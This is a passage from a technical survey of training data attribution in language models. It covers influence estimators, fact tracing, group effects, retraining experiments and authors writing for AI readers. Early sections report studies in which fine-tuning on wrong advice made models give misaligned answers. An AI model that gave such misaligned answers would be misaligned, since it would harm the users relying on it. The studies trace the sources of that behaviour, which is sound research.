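As a partial test, Vetter and colleagues cleaned up documents that ranked high for three of the features, presented each as an answer to a suitable question, and fine-tuned models on the resulting pairs. This did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. They then had another model write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on these raised its misalignment rate to 10.4 percent,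 while pairs inspired by random documents raised it to 4.0 percent.

Both the theme and the form of the text therefore mattered, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written prose. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the role of assistant. If so, a scan of pretraining text can find where the persona came from but miss the fine-tuning examples that brought it out.

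### Whether different models agree

If large models respond to themes and small ones to phrases, a small model's ranking of training documents should be a poor predictor of a large model's ranking. Researchers often substitute a small model for a large one because attribution then takes much less compute.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on data that cause emergent misalignment. They used three sets of 5,900 examples of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education. To define the query, they sampled ten answers to each test question and had another model grade them. Answers worse than average for their question counted in one direction and better ones in the other, so features common to all the answers tended to cancel out.

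Retraining confirmed that the scores were informative. After fine-tuning on the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth (1,180 examples) lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Each result is based on 12 training runs. Influence was uneven but widely spread, since the model remained almost as misaligned without the most influential examples.

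Paulo and colleagues then compared the rankings of 11 models from three families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. On the car advice, the Spearman correlation between models was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On the other two sets, it was sometimes negative. Rankings from repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement between models. If every model's ranking is about that reliable, correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.6 only to about 0.75.

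Paulo and colleagues found that filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually changed its behavior less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Size alone does not explain this, because scores also differed between models of similar size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the scores that transferred best came from a model of neighboring size, though the 14-billion-parameter model's scores had only half the effect of the 7-billion-parameter model's own. All of these rankings use gradient similarity and cover only one kind of advice, so they do not show whether larger models respond more to themes.

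*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports more agreement between small and large models. Their predictions generally correlate highly across different choices of training data, but for individual test examples the correlation depends heavily on the kind of test. These findings are compatible with the disagreement that Paulo and colleagues found, because two models can respond similarly when a whole data set changes and still rank its individual documents differently.

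Agreement may also be greater for simple, general procedures. Chen and colleagues extracted patterns from the training samples that most influenced induction heads in a model with 14 million parameters, then used them to generate artificial training data. This data also made the heads form faster in larger models. But the largest of these had only 160 million parameters, well below the sizes at which Grosse and colleagues saw influential text become thematically related.

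## Influential documents that do not state what the model says

Researchers ranked every passage in an 8-billion-parameter model's training data by its influence on the model's completion of "Disneyland is named after" with "Walt Disney". The top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after a man called Robert Gerlaw, although the training data presumably also mentioned the connection between Disneyland and Walt Disney somewhere.

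A supporting document states what the model says, while an influential document makes the model more likely to say it. If a document ranks high for influence but does not state the fact, the influence estimate may be wrong, or the model may have learned the fact partly indirectly, in this case perhaps by learning that places are often named after people.

Researchers can directly test whether documents that do not state a fact help a model recall it. They delete the top-ranked ones, retrain the model, and check whether recall drops more than it does after deleting the same number of random documents. If it does not, the ranking was noise. Reading the documents is not enough, because one can think of a plausible connection for almost any text. A second estimator does not help either if it relies on the same assumptions. Researchers can also delete every document that does state the fact. If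 the retrained model still recalls it, the remaining documents were enough for the model to learn it.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that move the model

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* compares support and influence at the largest scale, though without retraining. The researchers pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4. They then wrote prompts for 5,415 facts, such as the country Carleton College is in, and ranked all 365 million passages for each fact using TrackStar, BM25 and Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning.

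The measure of support was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of $1/r$ over all facts, where $r$ is the rank of the first passage that states the fact. Another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact, and a manual check found about one in eight of its judgments wrong.

To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model average this rise over the top ten passages:

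| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without its curvature matrix | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| The same, also without scaling to unit length | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much as BM25's did. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

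This test favors TrackStar, however, because gradient products approximate the effect of a training step, which is what the test measures. The test also starts from the finished model, and a passage that taught it the fact early in training may have almost no effect on it by then. The result shows that passages that don't state the fact can change the finished model, but not that the model learned the fact from them.

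The last row of the table shows how much the estimator matters. Without scaling, long, irrelevant passages with large gradients filled the rankings. One more training step on these passages barely changed the answer, so their high rankings were errors. The corrections in TrackStar improved both measures, but almost half of the facts still had no supporting passage in the top ten.

### What the other passages contain

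For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40 percent of TrackStar's top ten passages state the fact. Another 40 percent contain at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62 percent of the top passages contain at least part of the answer. Such passages may make the model more likely to give that answer to any question.

Some of the connections suggest how a model could guess correctly. For the completion that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. A model that knew nothing about Shumye could infer from his first name that he was Ethiopian and choose the capital. For the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam. But the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit advertises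 a podcast about comics and games and has no apparent connection to cars or the city.

The most common facts had fewer supporting passages near the top of the ranking than moderately common ones. The researchers attribute this partly to badly formed questions and partly to the small gradients of facts that the model learned early.

### Whether the trend with size conflicts with abstraction

TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for larger models and for models trained on more text. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. This seems to contradict the claim by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on more abstract text.

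The two findings are compatible if "abstract" means connected by meaning rather than wording. The texts closest in meaning to a plan or an opinion are about the same theme, while those closest to a fact state it. A small model may be influenced by any passage about someone called Alemayehu, and a larger one by passages about the right person. In both studies, influence would then shift from texts that share words to texts that share content as models get larger. Grosse and colleagues also treated simple facts as an exception to their trend.

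No one has tested this reconciliation directly. A passage that states a fact usually also shares names with the query, so its rank does not show whether the words or the meaning mattered. Ruis and colleagues found answers among the top documents less often for their larger model, but they asked that model harder questions.

In the Wikipedia test, supporting passages ranked about equally high whether or not the 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.358 for facts that it answered correctly and 0.379 for the others. The higher accuracy of larger models therefore does not seem to explain the trend by itself, although the 8-billion-parameter model answered 32.4 percent of the full set of prompts correctly and the smallest model only 16.3 percent.

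### Retraining without the relevant sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues compared the estimators with the results of retraining. They removed the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or mentioned a fact, trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, and kept the test items that only the full-corpus model got right. They then checked whether the estimators ranked the removed sentences highly for those items. They trained their GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

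To isolate a pattern from everything else in a sentence, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version from its influence on the right one. The precision figures below are the highest shares of top-ten sentences with the relevant pattern or fact that any of their three estimators achieved:

| What the model learned | Example | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
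| Order of words in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% |

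Many of the other top sentences had a related pattern. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" refers to a boy. BM25 had perfect precision for reflexives, where it could simply match the pronoun, but it did worse than the best estimator on facts.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten sentences under K-FAC named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent named both. About 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date, and most of these contained the correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Some of the sentences that name one entity are therefore probably artefacts of this scaling.

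Removing the sentences that mention the facts lowered overall accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for the model trained on mixed text, from 18.8 percent, and by 3.2 points for the Wikipedia model, from 20.5 percent. These drops are surprisingly small in absolute terms, but they amount to about a fifth and a sixth of the models' original accuracy.

The changes were also larger than the net figures show. The full Wikipedia model answered about 660 of 3,221 questions correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the filtered model lacked 261 facts that the full model had learned. If both counts used the same method, the filtered model lost about 40 percent of the facts and gained about 160 others. Some gains occur because filtering weakens competing answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to give Warsaw as the Czech capital. Other gains may be due to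 chance, since each model was trained only once and the data came in a different order in each run.

Chance also affects the precision figures. If a model lost a fact only because the data order changed, removing the sentences did not cause the loss, and even a perfect estimator would not necessarily rank them first.

The facts that survived are evidence for indirect learning, because the filter was broad. It removed every sentence it could find that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. However, it could miss sentences that used an unusual name for an entity. The test also offered an average of about 32 possible answers per question, so a model could sometimes succeed by always choosing a common one.

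### How estimators miss a known source

With natural text, a supporting document may be missing from the attribution results because it did not affect the model's answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026) therefore built a benchmark, CATT, from invented facts that a model could learn only from documents they had written. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, on these documents. In one task, each of 50 made-up functions always returned its own made-up answer. In the other, rules assigned objects to one of two queues, for instance based on whether a suitcase had a red strap.

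They stated each fact in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. If a fact has $N$ documents, recall is the fraction of them that rank among the top $N$. For the functions, random rankings would have a recall of 0.02, and the estimators had the following results:

| Documents per fact | Passes over each document | EK-FAC | TRAK | TrackStar | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
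| 5 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Recall fell for EK-FAC and TRAK as facts became more redundant, possibly in part because repeated documents hide one another's effect. But Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document in the first row 200 times and each document in the last row only 4 times. The experiment does not separate the effect of redundancy from the effect of fewer passes. Compression also explains much of TRAK's drop. When they kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, TRAK's recall with 50 documents rose from 0.07 to 0.51.

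They traced many of the failures to the way estimators combine tokens. A document's score is the sum or average of the scores of its tokens, but only a few tokens carry the fact. Small scores on all the others can drown them out, an effect that they call dilution. The usual loss makes this worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Yu and colleagues replace the loss $L=-\log p$ with the negative log-odds,

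$$L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The slopes of the two losses with respect to $p$ are $-1/p$ and $-1/[p(1-p)]$, so their gradients are related by

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}.$$

If the model predicts the answer with probability 0.99, the ordinary gradient for that token is one hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The token that states the fact then has almost no weight in the document's score, while tokens the model predicts badly have a lot.

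The remedy is to use the log-odds gradient and average only the ten highest token scores. In one test of plain gradient products, with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, the usual method had a recall of 0.01. Averaging the top ten scores alone raised recall to 0.30, switching to the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. On the queue rules, which remained harder, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55 on average.

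A low score for a well-learned document may still be correct, because influence measures only the effect of adding one more copy. The log-odds version comes closer to identifying which texts contain what the model learned.

The misleading documents raise a similar problem. Each repeated the query's wording and gave the same answer, but for a different function. Yu and colleagues count it as a failure when a method ranks such a document highly, yet training on the document could easily make the model more likely to give that answer after that wording. Their recall figures measure how well a method finds supporting documents, and only retraining can show whether those documents influence the answer more than the others.

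### Deleting every labeled supporting example

Yu and colleagues ran such a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an older collection of facts and Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million examples, then chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The collection labels 11,522 examples as supporting these facts, about 230 per fact.

They deleted 11,522 examples chosen in different ways and fine-tuned the original model again each time. Models that lost no data answered 86 percent of the 50 questions correctly on average. The other models did worse by the following amounts:

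| Examples deleted | Labeled supporting examples among them | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts about the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labeled supporting examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK's choice | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK's choice with log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC's choice | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC's choice with log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

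Deleting all the labeled supporting examples did little damage. Deleting the examples in EK-FAC's corrected selection did five times as much damage, even though it left most of the labeled ones in place. This is strong evidence that many of the top-ranked examples without a supporting label were causes of the answers.

Part of what the deleted examples taught was general. The last column shows that deleting EK-FAC's choices also made the model worse on other facts about the same relation, and Yu and colleagues note that some of the deleted examples teach a relation's answer pattern. For instance, examples about many people's birthplaces could teach a model to answer such questions with a city. Subtracting the 14 points lost on the other facts still leaves 32 points.

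The labels are incomplete, so some of the examples EK-FAC chose may state a fact without carrying the label. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because BM25 should also find many unlabeled statements through shared names, and deleting its choices lowered the score by only 15 points. The model also had knowledge from pretraining, so although it answered these 50 questions incorrectly before fine-tuning, it may have needed only a little indirect evidence to get them right.

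### Indirect evidence for grammar

Linguistics has theories of which indirect texts should matter for grammar, but there is no developed theory of this kind for facts. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore studied 15 grammatical patterns, using five models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that showed it directly. They ranked the rest with EK-FAC, deleted the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and retrained.

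As a control, they deleted random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. To reduce noise, they retrained each model with its original starting parameters and data order.

Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than deleting the random ones did, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the pattern. When Dai and colleagues removed a pattern's own indirect evidence, accuracy on that pattern fell by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 when they removed the evidence for another pattern.

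They also deleted 60,000 sentences with words similar to those in the test items, which did less damage. Deleting 60,000 random direct examples also did less damage for the five patterns that had enough of them. This comparison is uneven because the indirect sentences were the highest-ranked ones, while the direct ones were chosen at random. Still, direct examples made up at most 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any pattern, with a median of 5.7 percent.

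The indirect sentences often contained part of the pattern. One test measures whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" when a clause separates the pronoun from its plural subject. A sentence about several television personalities who "portray themselves" lacks that clause but pairs a plural subject with the right pronoun. Across the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, influential sentences met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

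The largest losses call for more caution because they mostly occurred for patterns that the original models had barely learned. On one such pattern, the original accuracy was only 31 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The deletion may have changed the model's preferences for particular test sentences there rather than its knowledge of grammar. The rules for finding direct examples may also have missed some, and Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand.

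## Documents that matter only as a group

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus state the same fact, and any 50 of them would be enough to teach it to a model. Deleting any one of them makes no measurable difference, but deleting all 1,000 keeps the model from learning the fact. An attribution study would give each document an influence close to zero, and anyone who added up these scores would wrongly conclude that the documents hardly matter.

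A simple curve shows the size of the mistake. Let $n$ be the number of documents that state the fact, and let the log-probability of the correct answer be

$$f(n) = -6.1 + 6\,\frac{n}{n+2}.$$

The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off:

| Documents that state the fact | Probability of the answer | Effect of the last one added (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | |
| 1 | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.09 |
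| 50 | 72% | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 0.000012 |

The first document multiplies the probability by 7.4 and the thousandth by about 1.00001. Since the documents are interchangeable, deleting any one of the 1,000 has the same effect as deleting the last. The effects of these single deletions add up to 0.012 nats, but deleting all the documents together lowers the log-probability by 5.99 nats, or 500 times as much. Deleting 950 of them lowers the probability only from 89 to 72 percent.

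The curve is invented, but a similar one would explain why Grosse and colleagues found that any single copy of the opening line of *Anna Karenina* had so little influence.

### Why single scores do not add up

The group influence of a set of documents $S$ is the difference between the log-probability under a model trained on all the data and under one trained without $S$:

$$I(S) = f(\theta_{\text{all}}) - f(\theta_{\text{without } S}).$$

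A group can be all the texts on one topic, from one website or by one author. Researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding up the influences of its members. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) explains why influence functions lead to this sum. They calculate the rate at which the model starts to change when the group's weight is slightly reduced, and the estimate treats that rate as constant until the group is fully removed. The group's rate is the sum of its members' rates, but the model need not change at a constant rate as the group is removed.

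The sum can be too high or too low. Suppose two documents together raise a completion's log-probability by 3 nats. They might be near-duplicates, so that either would have been enough, or they might need each other, so that neither helps alone:

| Relationship | Joint effect | Sum of effects when each is added alone | Sum of effects when each is removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 3 | 6 | 0 |
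| Both are necessary | 3 | 0 | 6 |

If a model has been trained on neither of two documents, adding up their individual effects counts the effect of near-duplicates twice and misses the effect of documents that matter only together. If it has already been trained on both, the errors are reversed. Influence functions start from the trained model, so redundant documents tend to look unimportant when researchers use these functions to explain what the model learned. When researchers use the scores to choose new training data, redundant documents tend to look too valuable.

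In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of relationship in pretraining text. They trained a language model briefly on pairs of texts and measured how its loss on a set of reference tasks changed. A problem that required a greatest common divisor and a text that defined the term helped more together than their separate effects would suggest. Two texts about the roles of parents and teachers in education helped less together than their separate effects would suggest.

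To predict such effects, they trained a second model that estimates each text's individual influence, $I_1$ and $I_2$, and the similarity $s$ between the two texts. Before training adjusts its two constants, the prediction for the pair is

$$I_1 + (1-s)\,I_2.$$

The second text adds nothing if it is identical to the first ($s=1$), its full effect if it is unrelated ($s=0$), and twice that effect at the opposite extreme ($s=-1$). The model predicted overlap well but was less accurate for the pairs that helped each other most.

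Interactions between texts become important in quite small groups. When Yu, Peng and colleagues selected texts for their joint influence, the selection diverged from one based on individual influence after about a hundred texts, which is less than a single batch in modern pretraining. They also pretrained a 412-million-parameter model on texts selected with their method, and its average benchmark score was 10 percent higher than with randomly selected data. Without the method's similarity term, the gain was 6 percent.

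### Right order, wrong size

Summed scores can still rank groups correctly. Koh and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best set of parameters. For each of five data sets, they compared the sums with the results of retraining for 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, such as those sharing a feature. The Spearman correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the sums usually understated the size of the effect.

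The understatement comes partly from curvature. The influence formula divides by the curvature of the whole training loss, including the part that the group itself contributes. Without the group, the loss is flatter and the parameters move further. In a model with one parameter, if the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, a more accurate approximation gives a movement

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as large. The factor is 1.1 for a share of one tenth and 100 for a share of 99 percent. The sum would therefore be least accurate for a group that is almost the only source of what the model knows about something, which is also where the group matters most.

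Koh and colleagues prove that the sum of the individual influences underestimates the group's effect in some special cases, such as removing several copies of one example. They also construct counterexamples, which show that the sum isn't guaranteed to underestimate the effect or to rank groups well.

### Adding an interaction term

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for overlap between documents. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the query, so that a higher value means a less probable completion. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ be the direction in which removing document $i$ would move the parameters, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these directions over the group. The estimated rise in the query's loss when the group is removed is

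$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla \ell^{\top}u_S \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_{\ell}\,u_S,$$

where $H_\ell$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term is the usual sum of single influences. The second, the interaction term, is a sum over all pairs of documents $a$ and $b$ of

$$\kappa(a,b) = u_a^{\top}H_{\ell}\,u_b.$$

If the query's loss curves upward, $\kappa$ is positive for documents that move the model in similar directions and negative for documents that move it in opposite directions. Adding a group instead of removing it changes the sign of the first term but not of the interaction term.

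If $m$ near-identical documents each have a first-order effect of 0.1 nats and every $\kappa/N^2$ is 0.02, removing all $m$ raises the loss by an estimated $0.1m + 0.01m^2$, and adding $m$ such documents lowers it by an estimated $0.1m - 0.01m^2$. For five documents, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25 nats, while the plain sum gives 0.5 for both. The correction therefore increases the estimated harm of removing similar documents and reduces the estimated benefit of adding them. It works only over a limited range, because the estimated benefit of adding documents shrinks beyond five and reaches zero at ten, whereas a real saturating curve would level off.

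Heo and colleagues show that similar training examples for a classifier are redundant when they share a label but reinforce each other when their labels differ because together they mark the boundary between the classes.

They tested the estimator on six combinations of data set and model, ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. For each, they formed 50 groups, usually of 400 examples that the model treated similarly. They retrained the model from scratch without each group and compared the change in average test loss with the estimates. The plain sum ranked the groups well in the easiest setting, but in the harder ones its correlation with retraining was close to zero. Adding the interaction term gave the best correlation in all six settings, with gains of up to 0.67. The good rankings that Koh and colleagues found for logistic regression therefore do not hold for every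 neural network.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) proposed an earlier correction, which accounts for curvature in how the parameters respond to removing a group rather than curvature in the query's loss. In a small logistic regression, the correction helped most when the group was more than a third of the training data. It was unstable in the tests by Heo and colleagues.

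None of the six models was a language model, and a rank correlation does not show whether an estimate has the right size. The new term would probably also fail in the thought experiment. It uses the documents' gradients at the finished model, which are very small for a fact the model already predicts well. With damping, the directions $u_i$ are then small too, so their products cannot account for a loss of 6 nats.

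Heo and colleagues used their method to select fine-tuning data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model, choosing 5 percent of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9 with the interaction term, 63.0 with random examples, and 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the individually most influential examples gave an accuracy of 19 percent, compared with 47 percent for random ones. Examples that rank highest individually can therefore make a poor training set. In smaller tests on images, selecting examples by individual influence left out whole classes.

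### Opposing effects within a group

A group's influence can also be small because its members cancel out. If 50 documents each raise a completion's log-probability by 0.1 nats and another 50 each lower it by 0.1, the effects sum to zero, as they would for 100 irrelevant documents. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measure the difference with Bregman information, which for a single query is half the variance of the members' influence scores. It is 0.005 for the 100 opposing documents and zero for the irrelevant ones.

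In their tests on three image classifiers, the summed estimate tended to have larger errors for groups with more Bregman information. To correct this, they divide each group into two clusters and calculate separately how far each one moves the model. The calculation also subtracts the curvature that the group itself contributed. For a classifier of dogs and fish with 30 percent of the data removed, the median $R^2$ was 0.945 with two clusters and 0.891 with the same correction and one cluster. $R^2$ measures how closely the estimates match the size of the effects, and 1 is a perfect match.

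The test provides little evidence about erasing a fact from a language model, because Choi and colleagues removed random groups, which rarely contain all the documents on one subject, and compared their estimates with the PBRF instead of full retraining. Their examples do show that a group's small influence doesn't prove that its individual documents are unimportant.

### Replaying part of pretraining with other documents

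Retraining without a group avoids all these approximations, and a large group may have an effect well above the noise. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made this practical by repeating only a short stretch of pretraining. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The developers of these models have published the training data, its order and many checkpoints, which are versions of the models saved during training.

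The procedure has three steps:

1. **Choose the facts.** The researchers looked for questions that the model answered incorrectly at every earlier checkpoint, then correctly at a particular one and for some time afterwards.
2. **Find the documents.** In the data that the model read just before that checkpoint, they searched for documents related to the questions.
3. **Replace them and retrain.** They swapped these documents for unrelated ones of nearly always the same length. They then restarted from the previous checkpoint and trained for 500 steps with the smaller model or 150 with the larger one. To test the opposite effect, they moved related documents forward from the next stretch of data.

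For simple facts, such as the capital of France, removing every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer made the model less accurate. These documents made up 0.5 to 4.7 percent of those in the stretch. The model's accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Removing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer prevented the model from learning the facts at all. This meant replacing 17 to 44 percent of the documents, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

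The gap between the two deletions is further evidence that documents naming only one of the entities help a model learn a fact. The researchers also suggest the model may have learned some of it from earlier data or by combining information from several documents.

For more complex questions, they replaced the 1,000 documents per question that ranked highest under BM25 or under DPR, a retrieval method that compares texts by meaning. Accuracy fell in every case:

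| Questions | Model | Original data | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1B | 90% | 76% | 86% |
| MMLU | 7B | 85% | 47% | 57% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1B | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78% | 65% | 70% |
| SciQ (science) | 1B | 90% | 48% | 59% |
| SciQ | 7B | 81% | 51% | 55% |

The researchers selected these questions because the original run had answered them all correctly. When they repeated the run with the same data, the model still missed 10 to 22 percent of them, which they attribute to small differences in how the computation was spread across processors. Facts that a model has only just learned are evidently fragile, so the fair comparison is with the repeated runs.

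Moving related documents earlier in training usually raised accuracy. With BM25 matches, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 12 to 59 percent on SciQ questions that it would otherwise have learned later, and from 14 to 54 percent on MMLU. The smaller model gained less, and on OpenBookQA its accuracy fell slightly with DPR matches.

Small edits to many documents also had a joint effect. Nadkarni and colleagues changed the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned professions for which the models showed gender bias. The edits altered less than 1 percent of the words in the stretch of training data but reduced the models' tendency to do better on sentences that matched a stereotype.

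These experiments measure how large groups of documents affect real pretraining, including any interactions between the documents and the effects of the optimizer. Influence functions can only estimate this. The experiments do not show how far off those estimates are, because the researchers did not calculate influence scores for the same documents. The groups are also imprecise. GPT-5 judged that only 10 to 61 percent of the top 20 documents for each question contained enough information to answer it correctly, depending on the questions and the search method.

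The results also apply only to a short period early in training. If later data contain the same facts, the model may learn them anyway, so a deletion that had a large effect early on could have almost no effect on the finished model.

### Two meanings of "diffuse"

When every document has a small influence, the documents may make many small, independent contributions, each adding something that the others do not. Or they may be interchangeable, so that each has little effect only because the others are there. The single scores can look the same, but experiments on groups would give different results:

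| Experiment | Independent contributions | Interchangeable contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a random half of the documents | About half of the joint effect disappears | Almost nothing changes |
| Delete all of them | The loss is about equal to the sum of the single effects | The loss is much larger than the sum |
| Add one document to a corpus that has none of them | The effect is small | The effect is large |

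In the thought experiment, deleting a random half of the 1,000 documents removes only 0.2 percent of their joint effect.

The small influences that Grosse and colleagues measured are compatible with both explanations. Both probably apply to a long answer, because its parts depend on different knowledge and many interchangeable texts may teach each part. Consistent with this, Yu, Peng and colleagues grouped pretraining texts into clusters by the kind of influence they had and found that texts in the same cluster overlapped more than texts in different clusters.

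Some earlier deletion experiments suggest that documents can be interchangeable. Random deletions did not stop induction heads from forming in the models Chen and colleagues trained, and barely changed misalignment in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues. Redundancy may also partly explain why some estimators did worse on the CATT benchmark when more documents stated each fact.

Gradients can suggest, with less compute, which training examples are redundant. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, measure how well a weighted average of a few training examples' gradients reproduces the query's gradient. If another example barely improves the match, it probably duplicates what the chosen ones already provide. In tests on fine-tuned models with up to about 1 billion parameters, common selection methods, such as taking the top of an influence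 ranking, often did worse on this measure than random selection. The researchers suggest that top-ranked examples are often redundant or are outliers that rank high for many different queries.

Similar gradients alone do not prove that documents are interchangeable. Two documents can push a model in the same direction and still both matter, as the first two documents on a new fact would. Deleting random fractions of the group and retraining is a better test, and it needs far fewer runs than measuring each document's effect separately. If results vary between runs by 0.1 nats, a joint effect of 6 nats is obvious from one run with the group and one without it.

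## What the spread of influence implies for a single author

An author's texts are a group of documents, and her leverage is how much she can change a model's behavior by publishing or withholding them. Some writers now publish partly to influence language models. Others reply that one person's work has a negligible effect among trillions of tokens, and the small influences that Grosse and colleagues measured seem to support this view.

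### What people who write for AI readers claim

In his January 2025 column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen gives several reasons to write for AI. He expects people to ask language models more and more of their questions, so a writer who persuades the models "even a smidgen" extends her influence. Flattering the models might make them more likely to pass on her ideas, though he calls this conjecture. A large and varied body of text would also let future models reproduce how she thought, which he considers a writer's best chance of intellectual immortality.

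The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a stronger claim in *You Should Write More Online*. He wants models to absorb his values and goals as well as his facts, and he would pay to have his website included in training data. He thinks early texts could matter most, because later models will learn partly from what earlier models wrote. As evidence that one writer can influence models, he cites a "Gwern" mentor character that appears in current ones. Another observer, Janus, traces the character to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3. Cowen had already quoted part of this essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024).

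The blogger Sean Goedecke wants models to share his ideas with other human readers, but he sees no point in writing to shape the personality of future AIs.

Scott Alexander is more skeptical in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. If a model averaged the religious opinions in its training data, he writes, his essay for atheism would be "a drop in the ocean", and only someone who published thousands of novels on the subject would make a difference. He also expects developers to train models to be neutral about religion, whatever that data contains.

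### The argument from diffuse influence

Attribution studies seem to put numbers on Alexander's image of the ocean. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's typical behavior draws on very many documents, each with a small influence.
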